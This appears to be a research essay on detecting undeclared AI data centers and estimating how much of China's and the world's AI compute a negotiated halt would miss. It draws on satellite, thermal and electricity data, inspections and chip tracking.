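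Software could do some of that work. Buskirk (2016), in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to recognize data centers in satellite images. The most relevant recent test is of a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed the only four sites below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

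Cooling requirements give a physical reason to expect a result like this. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and few American commercial buildings that small have any cooling towers, so a row of them stands out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

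The test is too small to establish the classifier's true detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites it included. If there were 10, detecting all of them would still be consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. If there were 30, the lower limit would be about 90%. For small sites, missing all four is consistent with a true rate of up to 53%.

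The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection performance could change anywhere in that range or somewhat above it, not necessarily at exactly 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100e and caution that this threshold rests on a single analysis. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, 10 megawatts would be only about 2,700 H100e. A site full of Huawei chips should therefore be easier to spot than one with the same compute from Nvidia chips.

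False alarms matter as much as misses in a national search, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate for them. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, 300 of which are AI data centers. A classifier that finds all 300 but wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so more than three quarters of the buildings it flags would not be AI data centers. Analysts could remove many of these by hand, but a slightly worse classifier would give them several times as much work.

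Any such test also has to use data centers whose locations are already known. Owners who don't disclose their sites may choose less typical buildings, and those who are actively hiding them have reason to.

### The dispute over satellite tracking

In late 2024, AI compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they think the number and type of chips and the power consumption are hard to determine from above. The federation replies that images can still independently verify construction and outdoor equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity.

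Heim and Pilz are still right about chips. Epoch AI's chip counts are only as accurate as its information about who bought which chips, as the Horinger example shows. But Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 can distinguish a 30-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one, which is enough to decide which site inspectors should visit first.

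The federation's reply does little to answer the doubt about tracking the spread of compute, because tracking that spread requires finding new sites. In its own report, the federation concedes that even very large data centers may look too generic to find without knowing their locations, and it describes automated detection as mostly conceptual.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should focus on tracking chips instead of buildings. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work, so a list of data centers would include many that a halt to AI development wouldn't cover. They also think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. But tracking works best for chips that manufacturers haven't sold yet. For the millions already in use, inspectors need some way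 to find the buildings that house them, and the paper recommends monitoring data center construction as well.

### Heat images

Thermal satellites record infrared radiation, which depends on how warm a surface is. They work at night and can, in principle, show whether a data center is running. The British company SatVu is the main commercial supplier of sharp thermal images. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that 3.5-meter-resolution images can show when a site starts operating and which substations and cooling units are active, but gives no error rates.

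SatVu's main example is an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) describes as a bitcoin mining company's flagship data center. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the image came from SatVu's first satellite, whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, in March 2026. The Rockdale image is reasonable evidence that heat from a very large site is visible from space, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish AI chips from bitcoin miners, which also turn large amounts of electricity into heat.

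Independent tests of thermal imaging on data centers are scarce. *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) lists tracking the heat of several data centers over time as future work, and the Federation of American Scientists also leaves thermal images to later research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones to confirm that a site is operating, but drones could not fly over Chinese data centers without permission.

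*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) provides the most useful independent analysis of the limits of thermal satellite imaging. Landsat 8, a public satellite, has thermal pixels 100 meters wide, so a 2,000-square-meter data hall would fill only a fifth of one, and its heat would blend with that of its surroundings. Clouds also often block the view, which contradicts SatVu's promise of continuous monitoring in any weather.

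Thermal images could be useful during a halt even if they never revealed a hidden site. Inspectors with a list of data centers could check from orbit whether the chillers had cooled down. Before relying on this method, they would need tests on data centers whose operators agreed to switch equipment on and off at recorded times.

### Radar and underwater sites

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the reflections, so they work at night and through clouds. They show the shapes of buildings and ships but not their contents or temperature. Analysts already use radar alongside optical images to follow construction and shipyard activity. For data centers, radar would be most useful in cloudy regions, where months can pass without a clear optical image. The Federation of American Scientists also lists radar as a subject for future research.

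Teague and colleagues examined how well these methods would work on a seabed data center, such as the one off Hainan. That data center is about 35 meters deep, where neither optical nor radar satellites can image it. Its announced capacity assumes 100 modules, but its owner had installed two commercial modules by February 2025.

Heat would rarely make even a much larger site detectable. The water's temperature rise is roughly the heat released each second divided by the product of the water's heat capacity per unit volume and the volume flowing past each second. In the most concentrated layout that Teague and colleagues considered, a 200-megawatt cluster would warm the surface layer by less than 0.3°C in any current faster than 0.17 meters per second, which is within natural variation. In still water, a 150-megawatt cluster would cause a rise of about 0.7°C, or up to 2.4°C in summer. Researchers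 have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant is about 30 times as powerful and releases its heat at the surface.

Satellites are more likely to detect an underwater site during construction. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables it would need, and analysts can follow those ships with radar and ship-tracking signals. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade an agreement than underground ones or ordinary-looking industrial buildings, partly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

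If the owner laid the cable before monitoring began, the best chance to detect the data center by satellite may have passed. On land, archived images can partly make up for a late start. An inspector who gets a tip about a finished building can search older images for the months when its foundations were open and its cooling equipment was arriving.

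## Using electricity consumption as a proxy

Satellites can miss a data center in an ordinary-looking building, but its chips still need electricity. Data on each building's power use would offer a second way to search for such data centers. For China, outsiders can see only national, provincial and industry totals, in which even a million AI chips are barely noticeable.

### From chips to megawatts

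The H100 is rated at 700 watts, roughly the most it draws. The server around it also needs power for ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards, so a server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) uses this figure to estimate that a 20-megawatt data center could hold about 16,000 H100s, but the calculation leaves out cooling.

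Engineers account for cooling with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of American AI data centers fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025. Their formula for a cluster's peak demand is:

Peak power = chip rating × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

One formula for estimating a data center's power draw multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.03 for server overhead and by 1.10 for the rest of the facility. For 10,000 H100s at 700 watts each, this gives 15.6 megawatts. Epoch AI instead uses a single multiplier of 2.5 for everything beyond the chips, based on a data center with newer Nvidia servers.

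| Method | Kilowatts per H100 | Megawatts for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure | 1.0 | 10 |
| Server rating alone | 1.28 | 12.8 |
| Server rating with a PUE of 1.10 | 1.40 | 14.0 |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.56 | 15.6 |
| Epoch AI | 1.75 | 17.5 |

These figures are mostly ratings, and data centers typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. Pilz and colleagues found a similar gap for supercomputers, whose peak power was about 1.5 times their average draw during a TOP500 benchmark run. Taking 60% to 80% of the figures in the last two rows gives 9 to 14 megawatts, so a busy site with 10,000 H100s probably draws about 10 to 14 megawatts on average.

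Pilz and colleagues checked their formula against clusters whose owners had reported a power figure and found a correlation of 0.97. This supports using the formula to rank sites by size, but it is weaker evidence for the absolute numbers, because the correlation would be just as high if every calculated figure were 30% too large.

### The same power can mean very different compute

As with satellite estimates, converting power to compute requires knowing which chips a site has. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Inner Mongolia campus at 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026, or about 480 H100e per megawatt before cooling. Using Cottier and Bye's 286 megawatts gives a ratio of about 270, which is too low because 286 megawatts is an upper limit for the campus and much of that capacity isn't in use yet.

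The table shows how much compute 100 megawatts of IT power would support at different ratios.

| Hardware | Kilowatts per H100e | H100e on 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 117,000 |
| H100 servers | 1.28 | 78,000 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C at Horinger | 2.1 | 48,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, planned building at Horinger | 3.6 | 27,000 |

An analyst who assumed H100s would overestimate the compute at Horinger by more than 60% and underestimate it at Colossus 2 by a third. The last row comes from Epoch AI's projection for a building it expects to open in 2028, so the ratio could change. Older Nvidia chips can be even worse than Ascends by this measure. The H20 is rated at 400 watts but counts as only 0.15 of an H100, so 100 megawatts of H20s would come to less than 20,000 H100e.

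Conversion ratios also go out of date. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI clusters' performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, an analyst using a three-year-old ratio for a site with the latest chips would miss more than half of its compute. China's growing use of Ascend chips has the opposite effect, and an analyst who doesn't know the mix of chips can't tell which effect is larger.

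### A million chips in China's national total

Electricity statistics give energy used over a period, usually in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a steady load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year. China consumed 10,368 TWh in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

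| AI compute, if it used power like H100s | Average draw | TWh per year | Share of China's 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 to 14 MW | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.001% |
| 1 million H100e | 1 to 1.4 GW | 9 to 12 | 0.1% |
| 2.6 million H100e (official total, September 2026) | 2.6 to 3.6 GW | 23 to 32 | 0.2% to 0.3% |

Ordinary changes in electricity demand are much larger than what a million H100e would use. China's consumption rose by about 490 TWh in 2025, at least 40 times their annual use. Weather alone can hide their consumption. The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that households used 6.4% less electricity in October 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 had been unusually hot in eastern and central China. That drop was about 7.4 TWh, while a million H100e would use about 1 TWh in a month.

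Electricity forecasts aren't accurate enough for an analyst to detect undisclosed compute by looking for consumption above the forecast. In July, the China Electricity Council expected consumption to grow by 5% to 6% in 2026. Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) reports growth of 3.7% over the first ten months. If growth for the whole year is the same, the forecast will have been at least 130 TWh too high, enough electricity for more than 10 million H100e.

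### What industry statistics add

China's energy regulator also publishes a monthly figure for "internet data services", which is much closer to what an analyst needs. This category used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8% from the same period in 2025. In October it used 9.9 TWh, up 34.7%. That is an average draw of 13.3 gigawatts, about 3.4 gigawatts more than a year earlier.

This growth is a rough check on the government's compute figures. The official AI total rose by about 1.55 million H100e in the year to September 2026. New Nvidia chips would draw about 1 to 1.4 kilowatts per H100e on average, and Ascends, at Horinger's ratio, about 1.4 to 1.8. The added compute would therefore need 1.6 to 2.8 gigawatts, which fits within the 3.4 gigawatts of growth and leaves some for ordinary servers. Growth of only half a gigawatt would have cast doubt on the official figures.

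No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated China's AI compute from electricity consumption. Such an estimate would be difficult because nobody publishes the share of the industry figure that goes to AI chips. If the share is 20% and most of the chips are Ascends, 13.3 gigawatts would imply about 1.5 million H100e. If it is 50% and the chips are as energy-efficient as H100s, the result is about 6.7 million. The official total of 2.6 million is within that range, but so is almost every other published estimate.

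The category probably also leaves out many data centers. *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* projects that Chinese data centers will use 289 TWh in 2030, more than double the 2025 level, so its figure for 2025 could be as high as 145 TWh. The official category totaled just under 80 TWh that year, if November and December resembled October. Banks, telecom operators and other companies that run their own data centers may report the electricity under their main business.

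Broader categories are less useful. The Hangzhou government's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026) reports 17% growth in electricity use for information transmission, software and IT services combined. In the service sector as a whole, electric cars have a larger effect than computing. Charging and battery swapping used 18.6 TWh in October 2026, and their year-on-year increase was nearly three times that of internet data services.

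Estimates of data center capacity also vary too much to resolve the uncertainty. Everlyn and colleagues found that published figures for China differ by a factor of 15. Their own count is just over 24 gigawatts, Goldman Sachs projected that capacity would reach 30, and Selvaraju and colleagues give 32 for the end of 2025. The difference between 24 and 32 gigawatts could power nearly 5 million H100s, almost twice the official national total. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since one firm may count only the power for computing equipment and another the power for the whole building.

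Researchers usually estimate AI's electricity use from data about equipment. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) assigns each AI data center a power figure using the first of nine ranked methods that the available evidence supports. It uses reported power if there is any. Otherwise, it multiplies the number of racks by a typical power per rack, or the floor area by a typical power density, and it uses the number of chips only near the end of the list. An analyst could reverse the chip formula and estimate the number of chips by dividing a site's power by the power per chip. But if the power figure came from floor area, the chip estimate would depend on assumed values for both power density and power per chip.

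### Provincial totals

A site is easier to see in provincial data than in national data, but only by a factor of about 30. China's 31 provincial-level regions used an average of about 330 TWh each in 2025. A million H100e in one average province would add 3% to 4% to its consumption, which an analyst might notice if nothing else changed. A site with 10,000 H100e would add about 0.03%.

Data centers also go where power is cheap, and so does heavy industry. A large aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts around the clock, so opening or closing one could hide a change in AI compute of hundreds of thousands of H100e. Inner Mongolia has too many data centers for a provincial electricity total to isolate one. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, describes plans for nearly 90 in the city of Ulanqab alone.

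### Flat loads and what else produces them

Meter records for individual buildings are far more informative because they show when a building uses power as well as how much. An office building's demand rises in the morning and falls at night, while a data center's changes much less. An analyst with hourly readings could therefore look for buildings whose average draw is close to their peak, remove the ones with a known explanation, and investigate the rest.

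Not every AI cluster has a flat load. According to ChinaTalk's estimate, chips that serve users are less busy at night, and training clusters sit idle between runs. A search limited to very steady loads could miss both, but including more variable loads would bring in more ordinary buildings.

Many other sites also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. The smaller an AI site is, the more kinds of sites it could be confused with.

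| AI site | Approximate draw | Data centers of at least that size worldwide | Other sites with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Crypto mines, factories, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone |

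The data center counts come from Pilz and Heim, except for the middle row, which Koopmanschap and Barten inferred from the other two. Pilz and Heim estimated 110 to 225 sites above 100 megawatts by adding up the data centers of large technology companies and comparing the result with the industry's total power use. They estimated another 225 to 1,100 between 10 and 100 megawatts. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together gives 335 to 1,325. Each range is a 70% interval, so by their estimate there is a 30% chance that the true number lies outside it.

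Pilz and Heim also warned that they had probably missed company-owned data centers and sites in China. They estimated that China had about a fifth of the world's data centers, which would mean roughly 70 to 265 Chinese sites above 10 megawatts. That range is almost certainly too low for 2026, because Everlyn and colleagues track over 1,000 facilities that average more than 20 megawatts.

Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centers because they also contain racks of specialized chips that run continuously. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts per site. The largest had up to 500 megawatts. If a third of the data centers in Pilz and Heim's count are American, the United States has about 110 to 440 of them. Including the mines could therefore lengthen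 a list of large American computing loads by 30% to more than 100%, although some of the 137 are probably below 10 megawatts.

China's 2021 ban on crypto mining should leave fewer legal mines to rule out, but some miners continued in secret, and they have the same reasons to disguise their power use as the owner of a concealed AI cluster. An inspector who found an unexplained 10-megawatt load would probably have to go inside to learn whether it was a mine or an AI cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes it as difficult to classify AI chips' workloads from their power consumption if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors.

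### Which records outsiders can get

In China, the most useful records are the least accessible.

| Record | Access for an outsider | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| National and industry totals | Published monthly | Growth of the whole data center sector |
| Provincial totals | Often published | Large changes in one region |
| Energy approvals for new projects | Some published | Planned power use at a named site |
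| Substations and power lines | Visible in satellite images | The most power a site could receive |
| Grid connection applications | Held by grid companies | Address, requested capacity and start date |
| Meter readings | Held by grid companies | Actual power use over time |

Grid connection applications would be a good way to find large sites early, since developers have to request power long before they install chips. But applicants may request enough capacity for several future phases. At Horinger, Epoch AI uses a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, so assuming full racks would overestimate the number of chips by about a third.

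Substation capacity can also overstate a site's demand. Pilz and Heim describe data centers with two complete power systems, so that one can fail without interrupting service. An analyst who added the capacity of both would double the site's apparent demand.

Meter readings avoid these errors because they record what the site used. Three companies run nearly all of China's grid: State Grid, China Southern Power Grid and, in western Inner Mongolia, Inner Mongolia Power Group. If Beijing joined a halt and ordered them to cooperate, inspectors could ask these companies for records of every steady load above a chosen size. Without that order, foreign analysts have no lawful way to get the readings.

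An official planning a halt from outside China would therefore find essentially none of the unlocated compute using electricity data. With full meter access, the amount found would depend on the size of the sites. A search limited to loads above 10 megawatts would miss every cluster of 200 or 300 chips, which one smuggler described as a typical order, because each would draw less than half a megawatt.

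Koopmanschap and Barten argue that meter data and satellite images complement each other because they are independent, so a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual power use. This is true for large sites, but both methods fail for small ones, since a 0.1-megawatt cluster has neither distinctive cooling nor a distinctive load.

Meter data would be better for checking sites that inspectors already know about. If a site with 10,000 H100s drew 12 megawatts before the halt and still drew 12 after it began, its owner would have to explain why. A sharp fall would be reassuring, provided the site had no other source of power.

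### Power that bypasses the meter

A site that generates its own electricity can appear smaller than it is in the utility's records, or be missing from them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively simple way to hide a facility of any size from power monitoring.

Chinese policy is making separate power supplies for data centers more common, for ordinary reasons. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) describes an energy plan that calls for connecting data centers to green power, and the Horinger cluster already has a demonstration project with its own wind and solar station. In Ulanqab, the energy company Envision's Galaxy Campus takes wind power directly and stores some of it in batteries. These projects are public, but they mean that a data center that draws little power from the grid isn't necessarily small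 or idle.

Generating power on site can also make a data center easier to see. Supplying an average of 12 megawatts from wind turbines that produce a third of their rated output over a year would take about 36 megawatts of turbines, plus batteries or another source for calm days. Satellites can photograph all of that equipment. An owner who wanted to avoid both meters and satellites would do better to hide the chips at a factory that already had its own power plant. A 10-megawatt data center would add only 2% to the load of a 500-megawatt aluminum smelter, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing it without the plant's generation records and the smelter's production figures.

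## Estimating what a halt would miss

Officials enforcing a halt could shut down only the compute they had traced to a site. They could estimate how much they would miss by subtracting that compute from the estimated total. Both figures are uncertain, and the difference doesn't show whether anyone is hiding the compute they haven't located.

### The world's unlocated compute

Koopmanschap and Barten provide the inputs for a worldwide calculation. They cite Epoch AI's figures of 20.2 million AI chips in the world, with 15.7 million traced to a named company and 15% in data centers that Epoch AI has identified. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100e.

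| World compute | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Tied to an identified site | 3.0 million | 15% |
| Traced to an owner but not to a site | about 12.7 million | 63% |
| Unlocated remainder | 17.2 million | 85% |

The fourth row assumes that all the located compute has a known owner. The 15% figure may also be slightly too high. It appears to date from the November 2025 launch of Epoch AI's data center hub, when the hub's sites held 2.5 million H100e. That is 12% of 20.2 million, which would leave 17.7 million unlocated.

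An official who confused traced compute with located compute would expect a halt to miss at most 4.5 million H100e, when the true figure would be nearly four times as high. Purchase records can show that a cloud company bought 500,000 chips without showing which of its data centers received them. Small buyers present the same problem. C4ADS found that Chinese institutions had obtained restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. An inspector could question those institutions but might not know which buildings hold the chips.

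Much of the world's unlocated compute belongs to large public companies that could supply the addresses if their governments ordered them to, so it isn't necessarily concealed. The located share also depends on how hard analysts look. The estimated coverage of Epoch AI's hub had reached 46% by December 2026.

Of the 4.5 million H100e without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of this, leaving about a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

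The limit is weak because the figure of a million is given without a derivation, and a company whose purchases are public could still put some of its chips in an undisclosed building. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 of them brings it to about 1.8 million.

### China's unlocated compute

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much of China's compute analysts have tied to known sites, so the calculation has to rely on partial lists. Epoch AI's older cluster database listed about 148,000 H100e by the end of 2024. Strider and SCSP listed operational sites with about 354,000 H100e of announced capacity, probably more than was running. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000 H100e.

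Some sites may be on more than one list, and outsiders can't check because the database's public entries for China are anonymous. If no sites overlap and all the capacities are correct, the located compute is about 580,000 H100e. If only the database is reliable, it is about 150,000.

The official total for September 2026 is 2.6 million H100e. It would fall to 2.1 million if a fifth were duplicates, and rise to 3.7 million if officials had left out 1.1 million, the largest omission that seemed consistent with the supply-side evidence at the end of 2025.

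| China, September 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total H100e | 2.1 million | 2.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Located H100e | 580,000 | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| Unlocated remainder | 1.5 million | 2.25 million | 3.55 million |
| Unlocated share | 72% | 87% | 96% |

The low and high columns each combine two extreme assumptions, so they exaggerate the range. If the errors in the two inputs are unrelated, an analyst can square each error, add the squares and take the square root. On the high side, the total could be 1.1 million above the middle value and the located compute 200,000 below it:

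√(1.1² + 0.2²) = 1.12 million

The same calculation for the low side gives 0.55 million. The remainder is therefore about 2.25 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.7 to 3.4 million. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the total, so checking the existing lists more carefully would barely narrow the range. Finding new sites, however, would reduce the remainder.

An analyst with commercial data might do better. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 Chinese data centers, and some of the unlocated compute is probably inside them. But a subscriber who doesn't know which buildings contain AI chips would still have to check the addresses to locate that compute.

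Some owners may also be outside the AI industry. In congressional testimony, Allen noted that algorithmic trading firms frequently own and operate data centers. DeepSeek grew out of one of these firms, High-Flyer, so a search limited to established AI companies could once have missed High-Flyer's chips.

### How small a site analysts can find

The chance of finding the remainder depends on how its owners have divided it among sites. China's 2.25 million H100e could fill about 23 sites of 100,000 or 22,500 sites of 100. Koopmanschap and Barten rate how well three physical methods for finding them would work at four site sizes, with and without active concealment.

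| Method | Concealment | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | None | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aerial images | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power records | None | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
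| Power records | Active | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They also consider documents and informants, which are less useful for finding small sites because these have fewer employees and attract less attention. Taking all the methods together, they conclude that most undisguised sites of about 10,000 H100e or more are detectable. They consider a site of 100,000 H100e difficult to hide but can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

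Most of these ratings are judgments, not test results. The limit of 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis, Clymer's satellite classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this analysis can't establish the smallest site that analysts could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller sites.

The ratings for concealed sites are even less certain, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe the subject as under-investigated. Their rating for power records at 100,000 H100e may be generous, because even a large site can generate its own power and so avoid appearing in grid records.

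Several proposed agreements would regulate clusters much smaller than 10,000 H100e. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with an appendix on locating existing chips, would require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s, a number that fits in two servers. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals that set thresholds in FLOP/s. The table converts these to H100s assuming 16-bit precision, because their list doesn't include the precision.

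| Proposal | Licensing starts at | Outright limit |
|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, about 100,000 H100s |

Officials could probably find an undisguised site that broke either outright limit. They would have little chance of finding every site that needed a license unless the owners came forward.

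### Combining independent signals

Analysts can find more sites by combining methods. If each method has its own chance *p* of finding a site, and the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Three methods that each find half of all sites would together find 87.5% of them and miss only 12.5%.

Concealment makes the failures of different detection methods correlated. An owner who disguises a building will probably also hide its power supply and staff, so a site that escapes one method is more likely to escape the others.

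Suppose half of 100 sites have careless owners and half have careful ones. Each method finds 80% of the careless owners' sites and 20% of the careful owners' sites, so it still finds half of all the sites. The chance that all three methods miss a site is 0.2³, or 0.8%, if the owner is careless and 0.8³, or 51%, if the owner is careful. Together they miss about 26 sites, nearly all of them belonging to careful owners. That is twice as many as the formula gives using the average rates.

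Tests on publicly known data centers wouldn't reveal this problem, because the methods' failures at those sites may be close to independent.

Analysts can also use a second signal to remove false alarms. Suppose satellite images wrongly flag 1,000 ordinary buildings, and power records independently flag 5% of ordinary buildings. Only about 50 of the 1,000 would show both signals. But requiring both would also discard real sites. If two independent methods find 90% and 80% of real sites, at least one method finds 98% of them, but both find only 72%.

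Officials with few inspectors would therefore start with buildings that show both signals and check the rest later. They could still waste time on cryptocurrency mines, which would also show both.

### What inspectors and whistleblowers could add

Inspectors can count the chips inside a building, which no remote method can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes visits in which they would do this at a data center and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips don't leave. Governments could start these visits immediately because they require no new technology, but the country being inspected would have to let the inspectors in.

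Visits to declared sites prevent compute that has already been located from disappearing, but they don't reveal undeclared sites. Finding those sites requires challenge inspections, in which inspectors may demand access to a place the government has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six included challenge inspections.

Inspectors need a reason to choose one building over thousands of others, and an employee could give them one. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers. Tips are most valuable for small sites, which may have no distinctive cooling or power load, but fewer people are in a position to report those sites.

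If each of *n* people who know about a site has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, that chance is 87% for a site known to 200 people and 18% for a site known to 20. These numbers are illustrative, and the real chances could be much lower in a country that punishes people for disclosing secrets. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely if the owner chose all of them for their loyalty.

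Intelligence agencies' other tools are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from computing equipment, and might help with an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby. Monitoring internet traffic may reveal little because the most distinctive traffic in a training run stays on the cluster's internal network.

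Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors control a site but can't determine what its chips are doing, they can cut power to the whole facility. They therefore consider finding hidden compute harder than controlling compute that inspectors have already located.

### Tracking chips before searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would prioritize tracking chips because AI development depends on them, and because a list of data centers would be too long and incomplete. A tracked chip has a recorded location from the start, whatever the building looks like. They suggest checking that location by physical inspection or, once the technology is ready, with a mechanism on the chip that confirms it remotely.

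Koopmanschap and Barten support this approach because advanced chip production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging used for AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. If every new chip went directly from the factory to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden compute only once, at the start of the agreement.

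The argument is weaker for China, which has its own supply chain, so control over TSMC would not be enough. SMIC makes Ascend chips without ASML's most advanced machines, and Huawei is equipping its own factories. Inspectors could monitor these large, known factories, but only if Beijing agreed.

Delay also makes the search harder. China's official total grew by about 410,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly 140,000 a month. Unless somebody records where those chips go, inspectors will have to search buildings for them afterward.

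Tracking new chips would not locate the 2.25 million H100e in the middle estimate of China's unlocated compute. If China reached its 2030 target of about 9.9 million H100e and tracked every addition, the share of compute that is unlocated would fall to 23%, but the amount would still be 2.25 million H100e. A halt that stopped every tracked chip would leave only those untracked chips running.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

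The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, has estimated how much compute a well-prepared agreement would miss. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The two countries locate existing chips and move them to licensed data centers that both can audit.

A supplement on covert projects estimates that a Chinese effort to cheat could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) by the start of the agreement without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still have strong suspicions that it couldn't prove. The estimate assumes that American enforcement and the Chinese effort are both competent, and that the Chinese effort starts one year before the agreement.

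The percentages apply to a stock that is growing quickly. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

| World stock | 0.1% | 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 million H100e (end of 2025) | 20,000 | 280,000 |
| 200 million H100e (scenario, 2029) | 200,000 | 2.8 million |

In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's stock.

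These shares are far below the 85% of world compute left unlocated in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, mainly because Plan A requires owners to declare what they have. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), 98.5% of existing chips would be located, because most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. The missing 1.5% is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it is closer to a bad case than to a middle estimate.

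80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, similarly puts about 99% of AI compute in large data centers that governments could declare. This doesn't mean that anyone has located 99% of the chips, and tracing a chip to a customer locates it only if the customer truthfully reports where it went.

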